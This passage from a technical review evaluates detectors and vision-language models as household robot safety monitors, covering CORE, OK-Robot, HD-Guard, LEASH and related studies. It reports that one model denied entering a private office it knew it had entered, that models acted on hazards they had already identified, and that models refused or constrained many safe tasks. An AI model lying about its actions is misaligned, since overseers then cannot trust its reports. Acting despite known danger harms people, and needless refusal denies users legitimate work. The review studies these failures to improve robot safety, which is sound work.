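Ravichandran and colleagues tested their robot against hazards that people had chosen. They designed twelve simulated tasks and ran each five times from random starting positions. In half of the tasks, the robot's planner tried to do something unsafe, such as driving past a line of cones or close to a working forklift. In the other half, the planned route was safe, so the filter was supposed to let the robot finish.

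| Source of the rules | Safe runs completed | Unsafe runs prevented | Total success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 98.3% |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 95.0% |
| Language model that had not seen the scene | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 55.0% |
| Geometry only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 50.0% |

CORE came within two runs of a robot that had the correct rules from the start. The third row suggests that a general rule book written by a language model at the factory may not be reliable. Without seeing the scene, the model produced generic rules, such as avoiding "hazard indicators", which worked only in obvious cases.

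In the two unsafe runs that CORE failed to prevent, Gemma did not name the hazard in time. In one, it listed a trash can, a table and the floor but left out a wet floor sign that was plainly visible in the image, and it concluded in its justification that there were no hazards. It named the sign correctly in the other four runs of that task. The one failure on a safe task came from errors in the depth data, which put obstacles on the map where there were none.

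The researchers then tested CORE on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.6%), failing in two safe runs and two unsafe ones. One safe run failed because Gemma was too cautious. The other three failures, including the two dangerous ones in unsafe runs, were grounding errors, in which the system missed an object or put a region in the wrong place. In simulation, both dangerous failures were reasoning errors.

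With so few failures, the difference could be chance. If grounding errors were equally likely in both settings, at least three of the four would occur on the real robot about one time in nine. But errors in depth are also a plausible cause. Spot's depth camera gives noisy measurements with gaps, so the researchers used another model to estimate a smooth depth image and scaled it to match the camera's readings. An error in the resulting image can move a hazard across the map even when SAM 3 has outlined it perfectly. On current evidence, CORE's main bottleneck on a real robot is finding objects and placing them on the map, which a better language model would not fix.

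### Results with risk fields

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues report that their system completed 81.4% of simulated runs safely, compared with 51.7% for an arm that only avoided obstacles. To count as safe, the arm had to finish the task without the held object ever entering a hazard region. Both averages include three scenes with nothing hazardous in them, and the separate results are much further apart:

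| Scene | Risk fields | Obstacle avoidance only | Rules from a text description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer near a plant | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving a cup next to a laptop | 60% | 10% | 7% |
| Carrying a raw steak to a cutting board | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the three hazard scenes | 66% | 3% | 2% |
| Average of the three harmless scenes | 97% | 100% | 67% |
| Average of all six | 81.4% | 51.7% | 34.5% |

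In scenes with a hazard, the new system was safe and successful about two-thirds of the time, while obstacle avoidance alone almost never was. The version in the last column turned the image into a text description before the model reasoned about it. The researchers based this approach on Brunke and colleagues' system, but it used free text and a different filter, so it does not directly test the 200-name list. Part of its poor result was unrelated to hazards. It completed only 3% of runs in the harmless drawer scene because it failed to name the object the arm was supposed to handle.

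The risk-field system failed to finish 18% of the runs with a hazard and finished another 16% after entering a hazard region. In the comparison of models, GPT-4o with tools missed 7.5% of hazards. The same miss rate here would explain fewer than half of the unsafe finishes. The others would have to come from SAM 3's outlines, the depth data, the shape of the region or the motion. The researchers do not break the failures down by cause, as Ravichandran and colleagues did, so it is hard to be more exact. Reasoning could easily become the bottleneck with a model that misses more hazards.

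On a real arm, the system moved the cup safely in all five runs and the steak in four of five, and the held object never entered a hazard region. With obstacle avoidance alone, the arm succeeded safely in one of five runs on each task. The system also rejected every attempt to put a fork on a toaster. The results are encouraging, but with 95% confidence, five successes in five runs rule out only failure rates above about 45%. All the runs also used the same few kinds of object, so they provide little evidence of how the system would handle a new kind.

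### Slow answers and old images

Gemma took 4.1 seconds to answer, enough time for a robot at CORE's top speed to travel 1.4 metres and a walking child about 4 metres. Finding the named objects took another 0.75 seconds on average. CORE's filter gradually slows the robot as it nears a forbidden region, limiting its approach speed to 0.1 metres per second at a distance of 40 centimetres, but only after that region is on the map.

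Gemma 3 27B needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, too much for the 16-gigabyte processor in Pätzold and colleagues' household robot. The researchers ran it on a separate data-centre processor. The 12B version would fit on the robot and answers in about half the time, but it identified only 67% of unsafe regions correctly. Alternatively, while waiting for Gemma's next list of hazards, a robot could use SAM 3 to search new images for those on the last list. It would then detect a second person quickly, but it could not detect a new kind of hazard until Gemma listed it.

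Neither arm system observes the scene again once the task begins. Brunke and colleagues build their map before the arm moves, and Sosa Guzmán and colleagues use a single image taken beforehand by a fixed camera in front of the table. If someone then moved the laptop 30 centimetres, the forbidden pillar would stay where the laptop had been, and the detour around it could take the cup directly over the laptop. A single viewpoint also misses hidden objects, so a phone behind a cereal box would get no protection even if GPT-4o correctly identified coffee as a hazard to phones.

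Taking a new image every few seconds would help with both problems, but the arm would have to wait for GPT-4o each time or continue with old rules. Updating only the positions would be faster. The list of dangerous pairs stays the same when a laptop moves, so the robot could rerun SAM 3 and rebuild the risk field without querying GPT-4o again. It would need a new query only when an unfamiliar object appeared, and it would need a way to detect when that happened.

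## Detector performance on robots working in homes

Most of the safety-filter trials took place in simulators, laboratories and offices, where researchers chose the hazards. The best evidence about open-vocabulary detectors in people's homes comes from robots that fetch things and put them away. These robots work among ordinary clutter, but researchers usually score them on completed errands. An errand can fail because the robot did not find the object, could not reach it or dropped it, and only failures to find the object are evidence about the detector.

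### OK-Robot in ten New York homes

For *OK-Robot*, Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) tested a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, in ten homes in New York. In each one, they chose 10 to 20 objects from the home that would fit in the gripper and told the robot to move them one by one. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, named each object, so the experimenters could not favour names that worked.

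Before the errands, a person filmed the room with an iPhone. OWL-ViT searched every frame for about 200 object names based on the ScanNet200 list, and the robot stored an averaged CLIP embedding for each 5-centimetre cube that contained part of an object. When someone asked for "blue body wash", the robot drove to the cube whose embedding best matched the phrase.

The robot completed 58.5% of 171 attempts. It failed to locate the object in 15% of attempts and failed to pick it up in about 25%. The paper calls the 15% "navigation failures", but the robot failed at searching its stored map, not at driving. After two rounds of tidying, these failure rates fell to 4% and 13%, and success rose to 82.4%. Reduced clutter does not explain all of this improvement, because the researchers also dropped ambiguous objects and moved others to places easier to reach.

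The attempts included some household hazards. In the first home, the robot could not locate a multivitamin container, although "multivitamin" was one of the detector's 200 names. It moved a power adapter in the untidied room, but failed to locate it after the first round of tidying. In the second home, it failed to locate the same blue moisturiser in two rounds out of three. Wording also mattered, as "red insecticide" failed but "red spray on brown shelf" worked. Someone writing a safety rule would naturally use the word "insecticide", and could not know which shelf it would be on.

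A person with a phone chose the viewpoints for the map, so these results do not show how a detector performs on images from a moving robot's own camera. The researchers measured the effect of tidying but did not count failures from motion blur or poor lighting separately.

### HomeRobot and perfect outlines

One way to isolate the detector's share of the failures is to replace it with a perfect one. Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023), in *HomeRobot*, did this in simulated homes, where a robot had to find a named object, pick it up and put it on a named type of furniture. The robot used either Detic, an open-vocabulary detector, or perfect outlines from the simulator. The researchers tested several combinations of learned and hand-written control programs, including these two:

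| Control program | Outlines | Object found | Errand completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Perfect | 66.6% | 14.8% |
| Learned | Detic | 21.7% | 0.4% |
| Hand-written | Perfect | 54.1% | 5.1% |
| Hand-written | Detic | 28.7% | 0.4% |

Using Detic instead of perfect outlines cut the number of objects found to a third for the learned program and to about half for the hand-written one. Yenamandra and colleagues think the hand-written program was less affected because it combined noisy detections on a map. The effect of a detector's errors therefore depends partly on the program that uses its output. Even with perfect outlines, both programs often failed to find the object and rarely finished the errand, so detection was far from the only problem.

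The researchers also ran 20 errands with each program in a real three-room test apartment, using eight kinds of object. Each program found the object in 14 errands. The hand-written program completed three errands, and the learned program completed four. The finding rate was higher than in simulation, but the simulation drew on 129 kinds of object, so the difference does not show that real rooms are easier.

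*Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports that 61 teams entered a competition based on the benchmark. The winners, UniTeam, completed 10.8% of simulated errands and one of three errands in a real apartment. They first used one score threshold for everything, and the robot often overlooked objects. Lowering the threshold made it misidentify more furniture, so they set a low threshold for objects and a higher one for the furniture where the robot would put them. A home robot likewise needs separate thresholds for different types of safety rules.

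A higher threshold did not remove every error, because some wrong furniture detections had very high scores. In one scene, Detic labelled a patch of floor as a table, and the robot would have tried to put a knife there. UniTeam used depth measurements to discard any furniture detection at floor level. This works for tables, which have a predictable height, but it would be dangerous for hair straighteners, which people leave on the floor.

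### Later robots with failure breakdowns

OK-Robot's map did not change after the phone scan, and a search always returned the best match, even for an absent object. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *DynaMem*. Their robot updates its map as it moves, and when it searches for an object, OWLv2 checks the most promising image. If OWLv2 finds nothing, the robot reports "object not found" instead of offering, say, a blue cup when someone asks for a red one. The robot was tested on ten errands in each of three real rooms, and people moved objects between rounds. It succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 30% for a system with a fixed map.

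DynaMem's method of deleting old objects could also be useful in a safety monitor. The robot removes a stored point when its depth camera sees past the point's stored position, within a range of two metres. Because deletion depends on depth readings, a missed detection doesn't erase an object that is still there. A failure set built this way could shrink after someone took a laptop away, but a soap dish mislabelled as a candle would stay in the set until it was moved.

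Cho, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *BINDER*, give one of the most detailed breakdowns of failures. Their robot has a slow planner and a fast video model that watches one-second clips while the robot works. In a controlled office, the robot attempted 120 errands with one to three objects each, and the experimenters moved objects and destinations during the errands. It completed 94. The 26 failures were:

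| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Object not detected when the robot was ready to grasp it | 3 |
| Object missing or wrongly located | 2 |
| Robot stopped to avoid a possible collision | 4 |
| No usable grasp, failed grasp, collision or drop | 9 |
| Failure while putting the object down | 8 |

At most five of the 26 failures were in finding the object. Cho and colleagues also ran ten three-object errands in a studio apartment and ten in a three-room apartment. The robot completed seven in the studio and eight in the three-room apartment, while OK-Robot completed two in each. The published breakdown covers only the office, so it does not show whether detection failed more often in the homes.

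The video model watches continuously and takes about half a second per clip, which would suit a safety monitor. But the robot adds only the reported objects that match its current errand to its memory, so it would probably ignore a hair straightener reported while it was fetching a banana. Comparing the same reports with a list of hazards would be a small change to the program, but Cho and colleagues did not test this.

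Two newer papers also describe perception as a smaller problem than other parts of the robot. *ANCHOR* (2026) raised success to 71.7%, from 53.3% with an adapted OK-Robot, mainly through better positioning of the robot and recovery from errors. Better detection did not explain the improvement, since both robots found the target 70% of the time in the paper's stage-by-stage results. Overall success can exceed that rate probably because some errands began with the target in view. The paper concludes that perception was not the dominant bottleneck. But ANCHOR's grasping rate was 80%, higher than its finding rate, and finding only 70% of targets would be a serious weakness in a safety monitor. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot completed 78.3% of 60 real episodes, and only two of the 13 failures came from misunderstanding what it saw.

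### NimbRo's detector and tracker

Pätzold and colleagues combined a slow detector with a fast tracker for NimbRo, the University of Bonn team that won its league at RoboCup@Home 2024. In the ten-minute final, their robot explored a mock apartment, identified the food and collected ingredients for a dinner. It had to change position several times before each grasp. The tracker, SAM 2, followed the ingredients while the robot moved, so the robot did not have to detect them again after each move.

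A tracker could help a safety monitor in the same way, but it also follows false detections, and in NimbRo's tests it lost some small objects among clutter. The system does not start a new track when a new box overlaps an existing track by more than 0.6, so a hair straightener first tracked as a hairbrush might keep the wrong name even if the detector later got it right.

To remove false tracks, Pätzold and colleagues added an optional step in which a vision-language model rechecks each detected object. On COCO photographs with GPT-4o, this raised precision from 49% to 64% but lowered recall from 43% to 36%, and it took more than seven seconds. The step may be acceptable for a robot choosing what to pick up, but it removes too many real hazards for a rule that adds a forbidden region.

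The researchers then tested the robot on 20 simple errands, using ten household items in two places. Each time, the robot had to bring the only object on a couch or table. It succeeded 17 times. One failure came from navigation, two from handling the object and none from vision. When they replaced the description and detection steps with an older model, Kosmos-2, the robot succeeded only seven times, and vision caused nine of the 13 failures. So even this easy test could reveal poor perception. In 15 harder errands, such as fetching the one upside-down cup among several, the NimbRo system succeeded ten times. Two of the five failures came from vision, two from planning and one from handling. The vision errors included confusing a power cable with a nearby HDMI cable.

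Pätzold and colleagues also measured the detectors without the rest of the robot. They used 64 crowded household images with an average of 18 labelled objects each, and 5,000 COCO photographs for comparison. Each detector received only the labels of objects that were really in the image, and the researchers chose the threshold that gave it the best F1 score on each set:

| Detector | Household precision | Household recall | COCO precision | COCO recall |
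|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Grounding-DINO | 55% | 46% | 81% | 70% |
| LLMDet | 45% | 45% | 81% | 72% |
| OmDet-Turbo | 16% | 28% | 71% | 54% |
| OWLv2 | 17% | 12% | 46% | 39% |

Even with these advantages, the best detector missed more than half of the household objects. But each label described one particular object by its type, appearance and location, so boxing the wrong mug counted as an error. A rule about all mugs would not need that distinction, so these figures probably understate performance on short prompts such as "mug". They also overstate performance in one respect, because the test never included prompts for absent objects.

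NimbRo's robot uses MM-Grounding-DINO, so the same detector caused no failures in 20 simple errands but missed 54% of the objects in crowded images. Much of the difference comes from what the detector had to do in each test.

### Why fetching is a poor test of monitoring

The robot trials with the clearest breakdowns had these results:

| System and setting | Attempts | Completed | Did not find or recognise the object | Other failures |
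|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-Robot, ten homes before tidying | 171 | 58.5% | 15% | 26% |
| HomeRobot, learned program, one test apartment | 20 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| BINDER, one office | 120 | 78% | 4% | 18% |
| NimbRo, simple errands | 20 | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| NimbRo, harder errands | 15 | 67% | 13% | 20% |

HomeRobot's other failures include not finding the furniture it should put the object on. The newer systems have fewer detection failures, but the errands and rooms also differed, so the table does not show how much detectors improved. Only OK-Robot's figures come from more than one home.

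In most of these trials, the target was somewhere in the home, so the robot could choose the best match. A safety monitor, however, spends most of its time checking for things that are absent. Paul and colleagues did 100 searches in each of eight scanned apartments, and about 30% of the searches were for absent objects. When they ran SAM 3 on every stored image, it wrongly reported finding 32% of the absent objects. With 100 to 1,000 images per apartment, that corresponds to a false-detection rate of roughly 0.04% to 0.4% per image, if errors were independent. Even a rate this low matters for a robot that checks ten frames a second, because it gets through 1,000 images in under two minutes.

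The caption-first search described earlier, which ran SAM 3 on only the five best images, cut the false reports to 7.5% but also lowered recall from 72.5% to 63.8%. This tradeoff may help a robot that would otherwise cross the house to reach an object that isn't there, but a safety monitor enforcing a rule to keep towels off hair straighteners would miss more of the straighteners.

A robot fetching an object can also look again if it misses the object the first time. If a detector had a recall of 46% and each look were independent, the robot would find its target within three looks 84% of the time. A safety monitor can use extra looks too, but only before the harm happens. For example, detecting a hot hair straightener on the third look does not help if the robot put a towel on it after the first.

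Fetching one object of a kind is also easier than finding all of them. HomeRobot counts an errand as successful if the robot moves any object of the right kind. Suppose a kitchen has three knives and a detector has an independent 80% chance of finding each. The robot has a 99% chance of finding at least one knife to fetch, but only a 51% chance of finding all three, which it would need to do to enforce a rule about keeping knives away from children.

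Tests of home robots usually don't count false detections away from the requested object. OK-Robot's detector searched for about 200 object names in every frame, but the published results cover only the objects the researchers asked for. If the detector had also reported a candle on an empty shelf, the robot could still have completed its task, but in a safety monitor the same error could block the robot from part of the room.

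The choice of targets also leaves out many hazards, such as children, pets, stoves and spills, because a gripper cannot pick them up. Robots that fetch things also tend to search where those things are usually kept. In *Decide Before You Move*, a robot with SAM 3 succeeded in 13 of 15 searches of a cluttered laboratory, looking mainly around furniture. It never saw a four-legged robot that someone had left on open floor. A pet or a toddler could easily be on open floor too, and a better detector would not help if the camera never pointed there.

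Fetching is harder than monitoring in one respect. OK-Robot often had to pick out one bottle among several similar ones, while a rule that protects every bottle would work even if the robot confused them. OK-Robot's 15% failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than a monitor's miss rate in the same homes.

None of these studies measured a detector as a safety monitor across many homes. Such a study would need to record every hazard present, including those the robot never approached, and count false detections over hours of ordinary use. Ten homes would be too few for a strong result. If each had one hair straightener and the detector found all ten, the test would rule out only miss rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

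## Tests of general vision-language models as household safety monitors

CORE and the risk-field arm use a general vision-language model to name hazards and a detector to find them. A simpler monitor would leave out the detector and ask the general model whether the scene is safe. Tests so far don't support relying on a general model alone. General models can judge hazards that a list of prompts cannot express, but they raise many unnecessary alarms and often answer too late. The monitors researchers have built from them also don't report where the hazard is.

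### The case for general models

Suppose someone leaves a pan on a lit burner and goes out to the garden. A detector with the prompts "pan" and "burner" could return the same two boxes whether the burner is on or off. To write a rule for this hazard, an engineer would need a way to detect the flame, a way to tell that the pan is on it, and a limit on how long the kitchen may stay empty. A general model can take several images and the question "Is anything here dangerous?" and assess all of this together, even if nobody has listed unattended pans as a hazard.

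A general model can also judge what the robot is about to do. For example, a phone and a bowl of water are harmless on the same table, but a robot arm could lower the phone into the water without a collision.

Newer models are fairly good at recognising such hazards in pictures. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 tasks with a short sequence of images, all taken from generated videos. The model had to identify the risk, choose a type of response, such as proceeding, refusing or adding a safety constraint, and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting everything right in 56.1% of single-image tasks and 61.5% of sequence tasks.

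Opus 5.5 was more often too cautious than not cautious enough. When a single-image task needed a safety measure, it went ahead without one 4.6% of the time. When the task was safe, it refused, asked a question or added a constraint 49.2% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 6.5% and 41.7%. A monitor with these rates would catch most hazards but interrupt almost half of the robot's safe tasks. It might interrupt ordinary chores less often, because the test pairs most of its single images with several different instructions, which makes safe tasks harder to tell from unsafe ones.

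### Alarms that come too early or too late

A monitor also has to raise the alarm at the right moment. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HomeSafe-Bench* with 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous. They collected hazards from a language model and from US hospital injury reports, then recorded the scenes in a simulator or made them with a video generator. People marked when each danger first became visible, when it could no longer be prevented, and when the impact came. To be useful, an alarm had to come at least 0.2 seconds before the danger could no longer be prevented.

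The table shows when five of the tested systems raised the alarm, as a percentage of videos:

| System | Before any danger was visible | In good time | In the last 0.2 s | Too late to prevent harm | After impact or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54 | 22 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 29 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 45 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 30 |
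| HD-Guard | 25 | 15 | 12 | 16 | 32 |

InternVL3.5-8B had the best overall score but gave a timely warning in only 22% of videos. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 94% of the videos at some point, but about seven in ten of those alarms came before any hazard was visible. Every video in the benchmark contains a hazard, so a program that raised the alarm on the first frame would flag 100%. With no safe videos to test on, early alarms are the closest measure of false alarms. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

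General models overlook objects, as detectors do, so replacing a detector with a general model does not solve this problem. When Pu and colleagues sorted the errors by cause, one Qwen3 model missed a critical object at a rate of 64.8% on hazards that were plainly visible or needed only basic physical knowledge.

### HD-Guard's fast and slow models

Pu and colleagues' monitor, HD-Guard, combines a small model with a large one. The small model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, checks one frame a second and labels it green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot. A yellow label raises the rate to five frames a second and sends recent images to the large model, Qwen3-VL-30B, which analyzes the objects, their motion and the possible hazard before making a decision. Meanwhile, the small model keeps checking new frames and can still stop the robot.

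Compared with the small model alone, HD-Guard cut early alarms from 45% to 25% of videos but barely changed the share of timely alarms. It raised no alarm in 13% of videos and raised one only after the impact in another 19%, so it missed more hazards by responding late than by failing to recognise them.

HD-Guard's average delay was 3.10 seconds, compared with 6.25 seconds for Qwen3-Omni, a larger model working alone. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel about 1.5 metres in 3.10 seconds, and Pu and colleagues note that hazards in changing scenes typically unfold within one second. They argue that HD-Guard makes up for much of the delay because it tends to react early, by 2.39 seconds on average, but an early alarm in one video does not help with a late alarm in another.

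The design could also miss the unattended pan for two reasons. The large model runs only if the small one labels a frame yellow, so a hazard too subtle for the small model to flag gets no careful analysis. The large model also receives only the last two frames. Pu and colleagues describe a hazard that HD-Guard missed because the important clue was visible only earlier. If the cook left ten minutes ago, those two frames would not show the departure either.

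### Models that are safe in text but less safe with a robot

A model's good answers about a hazard described in text are weak evidence that it will act safely when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when responding to text descriptions of the situations, but much less so when controlling a simulated robot in them. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to bring out failures and warn that the rates do not reflect how often such failures would happen in real use.

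Bhamidipaty and colleagues link the drop in safety to the models' frequent failure to understand their surroundings. This could include perception errors, such as not recognising the toddler, and losing track of what the robot was carrying. The count of 30 doesn't separate these causes. A detector with the prompts "knife" and "child" might help with perception errors but not necessarily with keeping track of what the robot was carrying. The study also found that Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations although it knew or suspected that it had, which is not a simple failure of perception.

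*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) provides stronger evidence that perception is only part of the problem. It tested six models on ordinary instructions that the scene made dangerous, such as clearing away a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. The models always received the information that revealed the hazard. Across eleven tasks, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10%, and Claude Fable 5.2 varied between 11% and 31% without a trend.

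In Alt's tests with step-by-step robot control, the models never mentioned the hazard in 32% of their unsafe runs. A better detector might have helped in those runs, but in another 55% the models had already identified the hazard and acted anyway.

In both studies, the same model judged the danger and carried out the task. A separate monitor has no task to finish, and the robot's software can block an action whenever the monitor rejects it.

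### LEASH and checks before each action

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, tested that arrangement. A general model, the planner, chooses a robot arm's actions, and a second model checks them at three points:

- The task gate checks the instruction before planning starts.
- The action gate checks each proposed action before the arm moves.
- The commit gate checks again just before the gripper opens or the arm pours.

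At each gate, the second model receives the current camera images and a written safety policy, and returns a score from 0 to 1. The robot may continue only if the score is above that gate's threshold. If the score is too low at the action or commit gate, the planner has to propose something else or stop.

The RoboRisk benchmark has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a real arm. In one, the robot must move a cup to a coaster, and a laptop lies between them. In another, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the arm is about to put a dumbbell in it. People judged the results and counted dangerous near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm. A safe success meant finishing a safe task or stopping an unsafe one in time.

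| Planner | Setting | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation | 11.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulation | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulation | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Simulation | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Real arm | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
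| GPT-6.1 Sol | Real arm | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Real arm | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Real arm | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Real arm | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

Harm fell and safe successes rose for every planner. The simulated results are stronger evidence than the real runs. GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs, three for each of 92 tasks. Counting each task once, this rules out harm rates above about 3% on similar tasks, with 95% confidence. There was also no harm in 13 real runs, but that rules out only rates above about 21%.

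LEASH's safety results are not due to the gates alone, because LEASH also gives the planner the written safety policy. In simulation, the task gate stopped only about half of the dangerous requests, and the planner refused the rest. Zhu and colleagues did not test the planners with the policy alone, so it is unknown how much the gates contributed. They report that for the two safest planners, more than 99.9% of the actions the gates approved were safe. But these planners propose few unsafe actions, so this figure does not show how many unsafe actions the gates would catch. The gates did approve some of GPT-6 Luna's unsafe actions.

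On the real arm, the four planners with no recorded harm all failed two tasks: moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. They mostly declined or never started the necessary movement. That is safe, but a home robot that can't work near people would not be much help.

The delay depends on the checking model. With GPT-6 Luna, each check took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more, which would add over three minutes to a run of about four minutes. Zhu and colleagues therefore used Jev, a "decision model" that returns a score or a choice instead of text. Jev added only about four seconds per run, but GPT-6 Astra's safe success rate was lower with Jev as the checker (80.8%) than with GPT-6 Luna (88.4%). No harm occurred with either checker.

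LEASH checks each action before it starts but does not monitor the scene continuously. During an action, only opening the gripper or pouring triggers another check. If a child reached under a hot cup during a long movement, the system might not check the scene again until the gripper was about to open.

### Detectors and general models compared

A detector has a clear advantage in **localisation**. A robot can stop or choose another action based on HD-Guard's alarm or LEASH's score, but neither output gives a safety filter the location it needs to define the column of space above a laptop. Some general models can write out box coordinates, but neither system uses them for this.

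The difference in delay between a detector and a general model depends on what the general model has to produce. The detector on NimbRo's household robot took about 0.4 seconds per update, compared with 3.10 seconds for HD-Guard. If Jev's four added seconds covered at least ten checks, each took less than half a second. A decision model may therefore be about as fast as a detector for a single yes-or-no question, although neither would be fast enough to track a running child. With a slower model, the robot could widen its safety margins the longer it waits for a new answer.

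**Repeatability** is generally better with a detector, which normally returns the same boxes for the same image and prompt. A general model usually generates its words partly at random. In Alt's simulated knife task, the six models each made ten attempts from the same starting scene, and 35 of the 60 attempts ended with the knife in the toy box. Since 35 is not a multiple of ten, at least one model must have put the knife there in some attempts but not others.

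Rewording a question can change the answer too. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Trafton, 2025) tested general models on simple table scenes, with questions such as whether one object was to the left of another. Small changes in wording that kept the logical meaning could make the models less accurate. Detectors have a similar weakness, so for either kind of model, a manufacturer should choose one exact wording and test it.

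Detectors and general models each have an advantage in **auditability**, which is how easily someone can trace an error afterwards. An engineer can compare a detector's boxes with the photograph and count the misses for each prompt. A general model can produce an explanation that a resident understands, but the explanation can be wrong, as it was when CORE's model missed the wet floor sign. LEASH logs a score for every decision, which helps identify the gate that failed but doesn't show which object the model missed.

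Both kinds have trouble with absent objects. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on COCO photographs. Qwen2-VL-7B's error rate was 2.1% for absent objects unrelated to the scene and 13.2% for absent objects that would have fitted in, such as a chair beside a table. When the question assumed such an object was present ("What is the color of the chair?"), the model answered as if it were there 40.7% of the time. Another model, Molmo-7B-D, did so 70.9% of the time.

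These are small models, and larger ones may do better. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because Grounding DINO helped decide which objects were absent. Still, the results suggest that a monitor should check whether there is a hair straightener on the shelf before estimating how far it is from the towel. General models can also reduce detectors' errors about whether an object is present. When Carion and colleagues trained one to check whether a phrase applied to an image, it did better overall than SAM 3's own presence score.

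### Combining the two

In the usual combination, as in CORE, the general model proposes words and the detector finds the objects, so both steps have to work. If the general model names 85% of hazards and the detector finds 80% of those it receives as prompts, the robot protects only

$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 68\%$$

of them. If a hazard is also on a permanent list of prompts, the detector looks for it whether or not the general model names it, and the figure is 80%. A manufacturer should therefore keep a tested list of common hazards and let the general model add names but not remove them.

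A general model can also pass a mistaken name to the detector. For example, it might list a kettle only because the scene is a kitchen, and the detector, given the prompt "kettle", might then draw a box around a steel jug. The detector's output would then appear to confirm the mistake. A general model is most likely to add objects that are plausible but absent, the kind that caused the most trouble in Khayatan and colleagues' tests.

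Information about states and relations can be lost when the general model passes a description to the detector. The general model might identify a pan on a lit burner, but the detector may respond to "lit burner" by boxing every burner. Keeping towels away from all of them would be only a nuisance. It would be dangerous, however, for the robot to put a towel on a burner because of an earlier judgement that it was off, since detecting the burner again does not confirm that it is still off.

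The robot could also treat the general model's alarm as a second, separate check. With the same invented figures and independent errors, at least one of the two would catch a listed hazard 97% of the time:

$$1 - 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.97$$

As with two detectors, the actual gain would be smaller if both tended to miss the same objects. The robot would also get the false alarms of both, and without a box it would have no position to avoid. Stopping at every alarm would be impractical with a model as cautious as Opus 5.5 was in Cui and colleagues' test. The robot could often slow down, look from another angle or ask the resident instead.
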